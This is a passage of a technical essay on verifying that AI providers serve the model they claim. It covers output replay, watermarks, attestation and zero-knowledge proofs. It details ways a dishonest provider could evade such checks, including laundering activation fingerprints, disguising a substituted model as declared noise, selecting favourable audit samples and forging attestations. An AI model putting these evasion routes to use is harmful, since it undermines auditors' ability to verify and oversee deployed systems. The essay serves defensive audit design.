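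s(i) = z(i) + T·g(i)

Here z(i) is the token's logit and T is the temperature. Each token has the same probability as in ordinary sampling, but the seed fixes all the noise. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a version that hashes the seed together with each token's position, so one seed covers a whole answer.

The provider generates an answer as usual, with a seed the verifier knows. She feeds the prompt and the finished answer into her reference model in a single pass, which returns the logits at every position. This is cheap, because models often process existing text three to five times faster than they write new text. At each position she regenerates the noise, applies the provider's filters against unlikely tokens, and finds the token with the largest total. Her score for the position is:

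d = s(expected token) − s(served token)

If the two tokens are the same, d is zero. If they were nearly tied, d is small, and rounding differences could explain the mismatch. She caps very large scores so that one odd token can't dominate, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from trusted setups. Because she feeds in the served text, her copy keeps following that text after a mismatch. In the exact comparisons of greedy answers, the copy went on to generate a different answer, which made those comparisons unusable.

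Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98 percent of tokens matched in 13 of their 15 honest setups, which varied the chips and software. The lowest match rate was 95 percent, for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model running in a different software package.

The size of the disagreements between tokens is more informative than the number of matches, because most tokens are nearly certain whatever the seed. Models compressed to 4 bits still matched 92 or 93 percent of tokens, and services using the wrong seed matched 76 to 85 percent. Using the size of the disagreements, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. With a few thousand tokens, it also detected 8-bit compression, which the rank-based test largely missed.

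A simpler check, which needs no seed, is for the verifier to compute the cross-entropy, the average negative logprob of the served tokens under her reference model. A compressed model tends to produce tokens that are slightly less likely under the reference, which raises the cross-entropy. But a provider can lower it again by reducing the compressed model's temperature.

For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cross-entropy was 0.38 for the original and 0.40 for the 4-bit version. Lowering the 4-bit version's temperature to 0.89 reduced its cross-entropy to 0.37, but didn't hide the compression from Token-DiFR. The average Token-DiFR score was close to zero for the original. It was 0.05 for the 4-bit version and rose to 0.06 after the temperature change. A plausible average cross-entropy doesn't ensure that each token is the one the original model would produce with the same seed, and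 changing the temperature gives the noise the wrong weight in each candidate token's total score.

Mismatched hardware weakens the method. When the honest baseline for the 30-billion-parameter model combined results from different chips, Token-DiFR's AUC for detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1 was only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

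### Activation-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR, which compares the model's internal activations instead of the tokens it picks. At each chosen position, the provider uses a random projection to compress the activations from several thousand numbers to a handful, which it sends with the answer. The verifier runs the same text through her reference model, applies the same projection, and measures the distance between the two results.

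Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999. The fingerprints also required 25 to 75 percent less data than those of TOPLOC, an earlier scheme.

Activation-DiFR should work on watermarked text without the key or the seed. A red-green watermark changes the logits after the model has computed its activations, and the verifier runs the served text through the model regardless of how its words were chosen. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from the design. A developer could then prove a good deal about its weights while keeping its watermark secret.

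Matching activations show only that someone ran the reference model over the text. A provider could write the answer with a cheaper model, then run the reference model over the finished text to produce valid fingerprints. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calls this laundering. Karvonen and colleagues argue that laundering costs the provider as much as honest service, but by their own figures, processing finished text can be several times cheaper than writing it, so some incentive to cheat remains. Token-DiFR avoids this problem because it checks how the service chose each token.

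### One watermarked token, replayed

Karvonen and colleagues did not test Token-DiFR on watermarked models, so applying it to them is an extrapolation from the method. The verifier would make one small change, adding the watermark to her logits before she adds the noise.

In the earlier weather sentence, the model gives "grey", "wet" and "windy" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the watermark adds 2.5 to the logit of "wet". The temperature is 1, so logprobs can stand in for logits. Suppose the seed produces noise of 0.90, 0.30 and −0.20 for the three words.

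| Word | Logprob | Noise | Total, watermark undeclared | Total, watermark declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | −0.69 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| wet | −1.20 | 0.30 | −0.90 | 1.60 |
| windy | −1.61 | −0.20 | −1.81 | −1.81 |

The honest service outputs "wet". If the developer hasn't declared the watermark, the verifier expects "grey" and records a score of 1.11. If the developer has declared it, she also expects "wet" and the score is zero. A false declaration gives the developer a worse score than no declaration. Under a key that makes only "grey" green, the total for "grey" would be 2.71 and the score would be 3.61.

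Over many draws of the noise, the undeclared watermark would cause a mismatch at this position 54 percent of the time, and the average score would be about 0.63, compared with only 0.04 or 0.05 for the 4-bit models in the experiments. The choice of token is unusually unconstrained at this position, so the average over a whole answer would be lower, but an undeclared watermark could still easily hide the effect of compression.

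It helps little if the developer declares the watermark's strength but not its key. Apart from rounding, a watermark with a δ of 2.5 can't produce a score above 2.5 at this temperature, so higher scores would need another explanation. But about 98 percent of the 4-bit models' tokens scored below 1.4, so a compressed model's tokens would rarely score above 2.5.

Replaying other watermarks requires different information. Exponential minimum sampling, one of the fixed-sampling methods, is the Gumbel-max trick with noise from a secret list, so the verifier needs the list instead of a seed. If the developer doesn't record where in the list each answer started, the verifier can try all 256 places. In the watermark described in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), the key and the four preceding tokens determine the noise for every candidate word, so someone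 with the key can regenerate the noise from the text alone. For tournament sampling, the verifier needs the key to compute the candidates' scores and the seed to reproduce the draw of candidates. A cache-augmented watermark also requires a record of the cache's contents.

### Replaying noise and altered reasoning

Noise added to reported logprobs is easy to undo if a known generator produces it. Suppose the service reports −0.56 for "safe" and the generator gives an offset of −0.15 for that prompt. Subtracting the offset leaves −0.41, which matches the reference value.

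Antidistillation sampling, which poisons a model's reasoning text, would be harder to replay because the verifier would need both the developer's settings and proxy model, and because the method magnifies rounding errors. In the earlier example, a difference of 0.04 between two proxy logprobs added 1 to a token's score. A rounding error of 0.01 would therefore shift the score by 0.25, enough to change many close choices between tokens.

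If the developer summarises the reasoning or deletes sentences from it, the verifier needs the original text, because the model wrote its final answer with that text in its context.

A developer could also disguise a model substitution as a declared modification. It could define its "noise" as the difference between a small model's logits and the reference model's. Adding this noise to the reference logits gives exactly the small model's logits, so every replay would match. Because replay confirms only that the service applied the noise as declared, the verifier also has to read the noise generator's code and judge whether the noise plausibly protects the model.

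### What the developer commits to

A workable protocol can combine several published designs, although their designers haven't tested them together. It starts before deployment, when the developer publishes a signed and dated record containing a salted hash of everything a replay depends on: the weights and their precision, the tokenizer, the prompt template and hidden instructions, the sampling code, the watermark rule and key, the noise generator, and the conditions that trigger any defence. The salt is a random number that stops outsiders from guessing the settings by hashing likely values. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) calls hashes of the weights alone "necessary and not sufficient".

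A developer that publishes the record before the test can't invent an explanation after failing it. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar record for watermark detection, in which the provider also states which outputs it promises to mark. A replay protocol needs the same statement. Otherwise, after any mismatch, the developer could claim that the watermark had been on or off, whichever explained the result.

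Seeds need input from both the customer and the provider. In Song's design, the customer's software sends a new random number with each request, and the provider's server adds its own. The customer's number stops the provider from passing off an old answer as new. But a provider that freely picks its own number could generate a hundred answers and return the one it prefers. Song excludes this from the system's guarantees because it saves the provider no computing. The provider could prevent it by sending a hash of its number before seeing the customer's.

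For each answer selected for audit, the verifier receives the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions, every token the model wrote, the seed, the version of the record in force, and a log of which defences acted. When the developer changes a key, it publishes a new version of the record and keeps the old key for as long as answers made with it remain open to audit. This need not take much work, since in Song's design a new sampling key requires a new commitment to the settings but not to the weights.

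### Choosing answers from real traffic

If the developer chooses which answers to hand over, it can choose only the honest ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way to prevent this. The developer hashes every item with its own salt and registers the list of hashes with several independent servers. A public randomness beacon, which many organisations run jointly, publishes a new random value every three seconds. The value published two rounds after registration determines which items the developer must reveal. The developer fails the audit if it can't produce all of them.

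*VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for networks of many computers, derives its random choice from a hash of everyone's commitments. The timing matters because a single developer could exploit such a rule by changing a trivial detail and recomputing the hash until it produced a selection the developer liked.

If each item has a probability p of selection and k items are bad, the chance of selecting at least one bad item is:

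1 − (1 − p)^k

If each answer has a 10 percent chance of being selected, the audit selects at least one of fifty bad answers more than 99 percent of the time, but a single bad answer only 10 percent of the time. If ten of a thousand answers are bad and the audit selects a hundred, the developer has a 0.35 probability that none of the bad ones is selected. That rises to 0.88 if the developer can secretly register five versions of the list and show only the most favorable one. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues require each audit to have a name agreed in advance, and each server accepts only one list under that name.

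The draw cannot detect answers that the developer left off the list. If each customer receives the salt for their own answers, the verifier can look for omissions by sending her own prompts through ordinary accounts and checking that the matching hashes are on the list. If the developer omitted 5 percent of its answers at random, sixty prompts would reveal at least one omission 95 percent of the time.

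Replay also makes privacy harder to protect. An auditor who only reads conversations can work with redacted copies, but a replay needs the original prompt, because removing even a name changes the logits. The developer would have to get customers' consent, or the verifier would have to run the replay where the conversations are already stored.

### What counts as failure

A missing answer, or one that differs from what the customer received, should fail the audit immediately. The audit should tolerate some token mismatches between an answer and its replay. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) replayed honest answers from four open models and found that 0.4 to 1.75 percent of tokens differed, so 41 to 87 percent of answers contained at least one mismatch. Between 10 and 40 percent of tokens differed where the two leading candidates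 were almost tied, but fewer than 0.1 percent did where the gap was widest.

They designed their rule to detect a compromised server that leaks data through its choice of tokens, but it can count other deviations too. The verifier first measures how often honest answers contain a mismatch at a wide gap, and takes a cautious upper limit q for that rate. She starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each new answer by:

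1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. λ sets how strongly the score reacts, and she chooses it using only earlier answers. If q is 0.05 and λ is 4, each suspicious answer multiplies the score by 4.8 and each clean one by 0.8. For an honest service with a rate of exactly 5 percent, these multipliers average 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If 30 percent of answers are suspicious, the score typically passes 200 after about 17 answers.

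Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues run seven such scores for different gap sizes and raise an alarm when their average reaches 200. The chance of falsely accusing an honest service is then at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring continues. In their tests, no honest stream set off an alarm. An alternative rule, which raised an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, did so on at least 98 percent of honest streams.

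The 1 percent limit holds only if the audited answers resemble the calibration answers in their prompts, model, hardware and software. An honest developer that upgrades its chips could fail the audit, so the protocol should require new calibration on trusted machines after any such change.

### Whether disclosure is a light burden

Parts of the disclosure are easy. The core sampling code is typically a few dozen lines, a seed takes almost no storage, and Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating tokens at a few dollars per million. An auditor who already holds the weights has something far more valuable than a watermark key. The claim that disclosure is not onerous is fair when the disclosure is a written description of the method or goes to an auditor who already holds the weights.

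It is much less convincing for the keys themselves. In the earlier 200-token text with 130 green tokens, someone with the key can see which tokens are green and bring the z-score down to zero by replacing about thirty of them with red synonyms. They can also rewrite an unmarked text until it has 130 green tokens and attribute it to the developer. Gloaguen and colleagues note that merely knowing which scheme a provider uses can make removal and forgery attacks stronger.

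A new key protects future answers but not those already published, since a forger with the old key can backdate the forgery. A leaked noise generator causes similar lasting damage, because a copier who stored old answers can subtract the noise from all of them, as the verifier does.

Seeds are sensitive too, because a customer who knows the noise can learn about the logits from each word the model chooses. In the weather example, a service that writes "wet" despite noise favouring "grey" by 0.6 must have given "wet" a logit at least 0.6 higher than that of "grey". Someone trying to copy the model could narrow down the gaps between logits by repeating a prompt with chosen seeds, so developers that withhold logprobs have a reason to withhold seeds as well. They could release seeds only to auditors.

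### Who should hold the keys

Giving the keys directly to the verifier allows the strongest check, because she can run every step herself. But a leak becomes more likely as more verifiers hold the keys, and it does more damage when several models share a key, as some of Anthropic's appear to. Using a separate key for each model would limit that damage.

A trusted third party could hold the keys and the weights, run the replays and report the results. This reduces the number of copies of the keys and weights, but others have to trust its reports. *DHMark* (2026) describes the same choice in watermark detection, where an outsider must either obtain the secret key or query the issuer's private detector. A verifier could test the third party by secretly including answers she generated with a compressed model and checking that the third party rejects them.

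The developer could also disclose keys only after retiring them. The hash in the signed record prevents the developer from swapping in a different key later, and a leak of a retired key can't affect new answers. The drawback is delay, since a model substitution could continue until the key is retired. Changing keys daily would shorten the delay, and letting the beacon choose which days' keys to disclose would expose only a few of them.

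However, changing the key often makes the watermark less useful. If the key changed daily, a detector that doesn't know a text's date would have to try 365 keys for each year. A z-score of 4.2 would then arise by chance about once in 250 texts instead of once in 90,000. The developer would need a higher threshold and would miss more short texts.

Developers may be able to use cryptography to avoid handing over their watermark keys. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) considers a developer that sues over a copied model and has to reveal its key in court, where it may leak. It proposes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that the developer ran the detector correctly without revealing the key. The proof can show whether a text carries the watermark but not which model wrote it, so it can't replace a replay.

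The system by Luan and colleagues comes closer. The auditor sends disguised pairs of contexts and words, and the provider returns keyed results with a proof that it used the key in its public record. The auditor learns which words are green without revealing the text or the result to the provider. A verifier could probably use this for replay by asking only about words that score close enough to the top word for the watermark to change which one is chosen. In the weather example she would need the colours of all three words, but where one word is nearly certain she might need none. The provider would have to limit such queries, because Luan and colleagues show that someone with enough exact answers from the detector can assemble text that passes as watermarked.

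Song has the provider prove that its answer follows from committed weights, hidden prompts and a secret sampling key. At the default settings, though, a provider could substitute just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on one graphics processor.

### Where replay is possible today

Replaying an output requires the weights, the exact sampling procedure and the seed. Customers of closed models have none of these, and Song points out that they also can't see the full context, which may include hidden instructions. Even where an interface accepts a seed, the provider has to disclose how its software turns the seed into noise before anyone else can replay the output.

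Interfaces are also becoming less open. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues checked in August 2026, Anthropic's main interface still had no field for logprobs, OpenAI's feature list for GPT-5.6 didn't include them, and Google had marked its logprob controls for Gemini 3.x as deprecated. An auditor would need a special arrangement with these companies to run a replay that relies on their seeds.

Speculative decoding, a common engineering shortcut, complicates replay further. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to replay one version of this by having the server record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or an extra token. They have not tested the method, and other versions of speculative decoding would need their own rules.

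For open models, verifiers can avoid needing the seed by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the sampling noise. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. At Cerebras and DeepInfra, an older prompt template probably explained much of the gap.

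A red-green watermark would still affect tests at temperature zero, so the verifier would need the watermark's key. A dishonest provider could also serve the genuine model only for requests at that temperature and use a cheaper model for all others.

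## Verifying the weights and code instead of the outputs

Replay uses an answer to infer which model produced it, so the verifier has to reproduce every protective change made to that answer. She can avoid this by checking the weights and software on the provider's machines. A watermark then causes no false alarm, because the check doesn't involve the answers. But if the check leaves out the software that runs after the model, that software could change the answers in ways nobody approved.

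### Hashing the weights

Chan and colleagues propose the simplest check, which applies to developers who rent their computers from a trusted company. The data trust sends that company a hash of the final weights. If the weights the developer wants to run have a different hash, the company refuses to deploy them and notifies the trust, which starts regulatory action.

Changing one digit of one weight produces a completely different hash, so this check catches the 8-bit compression that tests on text often miss. It also catches harmless changes, so a developer that converts the reviewed weights to another number format would need approval for a new hash.

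The method fails on the developer's own hardware because the developer would be the one computing the hash. It could hash the reviewed file, report the correct result, and load a different file. An outsider cannot check that the reported hash matches what is in the machine's memory.

Even an honestly reported hash covers only the weights. In the "The bridge is" example, the watermark adds 1 to the logit of "stable" after the model has computed its logits, so it doesn't change the hash. That suits a developer who wants to keep its key secret. However, the hash would also stay the same if the developer added hidden instructions to every prompt, or loaded the reviewed weights and then sent most requests to a cheaper model. To rule this out, the developer would have to hash the serving software as well, and control what that software can load or contact once it is running.

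### Attestation

Secure hardware can check the software automatically. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. When software loads there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed statement is called an attestation, and the hash in it is called the measurement. A verifier elsewhere checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one she expects.

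Cai and colleagues describe how to extend the check from the startup software to the model. The processor measures the core of the operating system and a small startup program. The startup program checks the rest of the disk, including the inference software, and the inference software checks the hash of the weights. The inference software also generates its own encryption key inside the protected machine, so users can confirm that they have reached this software, and the provider can't alter its answers in transit.

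Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need the same protection. NVIDIA's version encrypts the link between the main processor and the GPU, and the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The GPU releases the keys for these links only after it passes attestation.

Cai and colleagues measured the overhead with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100. With one request at a time, throughput fell by 15 percent, from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, it fell by under 3 percent, from 971 to 943. The second figure matters more to a provider, which serves many users and charges by the token. The wait for the first token grew by 9 percent with one request and 16 percent with 64.

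*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives similar figures, with an overhead of under 7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. The overhead seems to be smaller for larger models, which is encouraging for frontier systems. But Cai and colleagues tested on a single GPU, so they didn't measure the overhead of encrypting traffic between many GPUs.

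### Measuring a watermark without revealing its key

Cai and colleagues' design could accommodate a watermark, although they did not include one. The developer would put the watermark's code in the measured software and leave the key out. Once the attestation passed, the developer would send the key to the protected machine over an encrypted connection. The software would hash the key with a salt, compare the result with a value in its measured settings, and run only if the two matched. The verifier would then know the green-list rule and the strength δ, and would know that the key had not changed without learning the key.

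The secret input should be small, such as a 32-byte key, because a large file of secret "noise settings" could contain a second model. Measured code also makes it harder to disguise a substitution as noise. Software that computed its noise from a smaller model would have to load that model, which anyone reading the source code could see.

Triggered defences are harder to check because they depend on account histories, which the developer probably stores outside the protected machine. The developer could send the machine a flag marking an account as suspicious. The verifier wouldn't know which accounts were flagged, but she could read the code to see the most a flag could change an answer. The measurement wouldn't cover a separate server that rewrote the text after it left the protected machine. Encrypting the answer from the protected machine to the user prevents such rewriting.

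A measurement is a long number that an auditor can't interpret on its own. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) lists what else the auditor needs: the source code, published fingerprints of the software built from that code, and public logs of what ran and when. The auditor also has to be able to rebuild the software and get the same fingerprint, or else trust whoever built it.

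The list of approved fingerprints also has to stay current, because an old list might still approve software with a known security hole. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) includes the list's freshness among the things that determine how strong an attestation is, along with the TEE itself and trust in the hardware vendor.

The weights of a closed model can stay private. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one hash and checking that the hash never changes. Publishing the source code is harder when it contains secret defences. A developer that follows the US agencies' advice and quietly alters answers for suspected distillers won't want them to read the code that does it. An auditor could instead inspect the code in confidence and publish only the hash of the version she approved, but everyone else would then have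 to trust her assessment.

### Attacks and commercial use

A TEE normally protects a customer from a cloud company's staff or from hackers. Here the developer being checked owns the machine and can open it up. NVIDIA's attestation for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out. A developer that extracted a chip's signing key could sign the measurement of the approved software while running something else. For a high-stakes audit, it would be safer to put the attested machines in a data centre the developer doesn't control.

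Miller describes a recent incident that raises doubts about TEE providers. The security researcher HD Moore hid made-up secrets in prompts to various AI companies to see whether anybody would try to use them. The marketplace OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, one of them apparently Phala, which offers only TEE-based inference. This is a bad sign for a service that sells privacy, but three providers are a tiny sample, and it is unclear whether someone broke the hardware's protection or obtained the prompts elsewhere along the route.

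When *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the largest vendors' interfaces in September 2026, they had not made attested inference generally available. Google and Amazon rented out TEE machines but did not offer attestation through their model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock. OpenAI and Anthropic did not document attestation either. *Beyond Training* still rated the technology "near-term", because companies could adapt existing infrastructure if a regulator required it within two or three years.

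Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already use TEEs as a selling point, and OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, according to Miller. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published earlier by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes a design in which servers must pass a trustworthiness check before they can read encrypted data. Its stated aims include protecting user data and model weights. A system built for those purposes would already have most of the parts needed to identify the model, but the developer would still have to add the weights' hash to what users can check.

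### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a chip. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, much as a salted hash would. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

To build such a proof, the provider writes the model's calculation as a large set of equations that link each intermediate number to earlier ones. The provider commits to all these numbers, and the verifier checks random combinations of the equations. A false calculation would almost certainly fail this check. Random masking hides the numbers from the verifier, which makes the proof zero-knowledge.

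The equations use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime, as hours do on a clock. If the prime were 7, 9 and 2 would count as equal, and a dishonest provider could swap one for the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and proves that no equation ever wraps. The margin is small, because summing 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can already give about 540 million.

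Rounding makes an ordinary model's results vary slightly between machines, so Solberg proves an integer version of the model, in which every rounding step has exactly one correct result. The provider has to serve this integer version, since a proof about it doesn't cover answers from the original.

### What proofs cost

Reported proving times used to be prohibitive. Karvonen and colleagues cite about 800 seconds per forward pass for zkLLM on a 13-billion-parameter model, and about 2,650 seconds per token for ZKTorch on a 7-billion-parameter model. They also repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. That estimate multiplies the time for one pass by the number of tokens, which is probably too pessimistic because a single pass can cover a whole finished answer. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues,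 February 2026) still described zero-knowledge verification as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

Proving inference became much faster in November, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. On one H100, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens per second, or a thousand tokens in about nine seconds. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof of the same model took 14.3 hours for a thousand tokens.

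A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. On average, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load. Song notes that this baseline measures processing existing text, which is faster than writing new text, so the overhead for a normal chatbot answer should be smaller.

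A developer would not prove every answer at that overhead. But if a public random draw selected one in a thousand answers after they were served, proving only those would add less than 10 percent to the developer's computing costs.

Solberg's system takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU and costs about 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, depending on the model and the amount of text. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. The system therefore suits open models and auditors who are allowed to see the weights.

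The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B also has the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3 percent of positions. Solberg's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 2 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so the loss of quality is small. But an evaluator who reviewed the original would have to review the integer version too, or add it to her list of permitted configurations.

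A much faster approach checks only a small part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a 7-billion-parameter model's intermediate values takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking a proof takes 12 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model of that size. But each proof includes the weights it checks, so a developer that answered many such checks would gradually reveal its closed model's weights.

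### Putting the watermark inside the proof

FlashProve does not cover sampling, according to Solberg. By default, a proof covers one token and shows that it is the model's most likely next token. In the earlier weather sentence, that token is "grey", but the red-green watermark makes "wet" the most likely choice. A provider that returned "wet" would have run the committed weights but still couldn't produce a valid proof. An optional setting checks every token in an answer against a looser rule. That might let "wet" pass, but it would not show that the watermark caused the choice.

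Solberg's proofs cover sampling, using a seed that the provider can't choose, and they confirm that the provider didn't cut the answer short. Covering a red-green watermark too would add modestly to the proving work. With half of a 100,000-token vocabulary green, the software needs 100,000 random-looking bits at each position, or about 200 steps of Solberg's hash function. The system can prove one step in 2.8 microseconds, so the green lists for 4,096 tokens would add about 2 seconds to the 92.5 seconds, plus the work of committing to the extra numbers. However, the system would need a zero-knowledge layer, which it currently lacks, to keep the watermark key secret.

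Song's design comes closest to what a watermarking developer needs, because its proofs already cover the sampling rule and its secret key. A watermark could be part of that rule, although Song hasn't tested one. The first version excludes logprobs, so the proof wouldn't cover noise added to them. It also excludes summaries of the model's reasoning, unless the developer makes a separate commitment for the model that writes them.

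Song's proofs check random samples of the calculation and allow for ordinary rounding, so the provider can keep serving its usual model. If the provider cheats on half of the work, which is the default limit, the chance that 105 independent samples all miss the bad parts is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider would have less than one chance in a trillion of producing a false proof. Lowering the limit to one tenth requires 691 samples instead of 105 in each of three groups, and proving then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

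### Whom the verifier has to trust

The table compares the three methods. The costs come from different models and machines, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Is protective code inside the check? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | The company that runs the computers | Only if the company also checks the software | Very low |
| Attestation | The chip makers, the machine's physical security, and whoever reviewed the code | Yes, if it runs in the measured software | 3 to 15 percent less throughput for an 8-billion-parameter model |
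| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the software that checks proofs | Not in FlashProve; Song's design could include a watermark | 72 to 94 times the computing in FlashProve |

Relying on a proof means trusting the software that checks it. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the FlashProve protocol rejects false claims, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. An error in the checking software could cause it to accept a false proof. An error in the software that generates proofs would mainly harm the developer, because it could reveal the weights or leave an honest answer without a valid proof.

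Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can also help when only the developer has the final weights, a case in which Chan and colleagues conceded in 2023 that they saw little a trust could do. An evaluator can test the model through a service that attaches an attestation or a proof to each answer, and record the weights' hash or commitment. Customers then check that their own answers carry the same hash or commitment. The evaluator never has to hold the weights, and if the check also covers the serving software, customers know that they are getting the model she tested. A weight hash can give the same assurance if the evaluator runs her tests on the trusted company's machines.

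The data trust would still need to know that the deployed model came from the training it inspected, and a commitment published at launch doesn't show where the weights came from. The developer would have to commit to the final weights during the training check, while the trust could still compare them with the last checkpoint.
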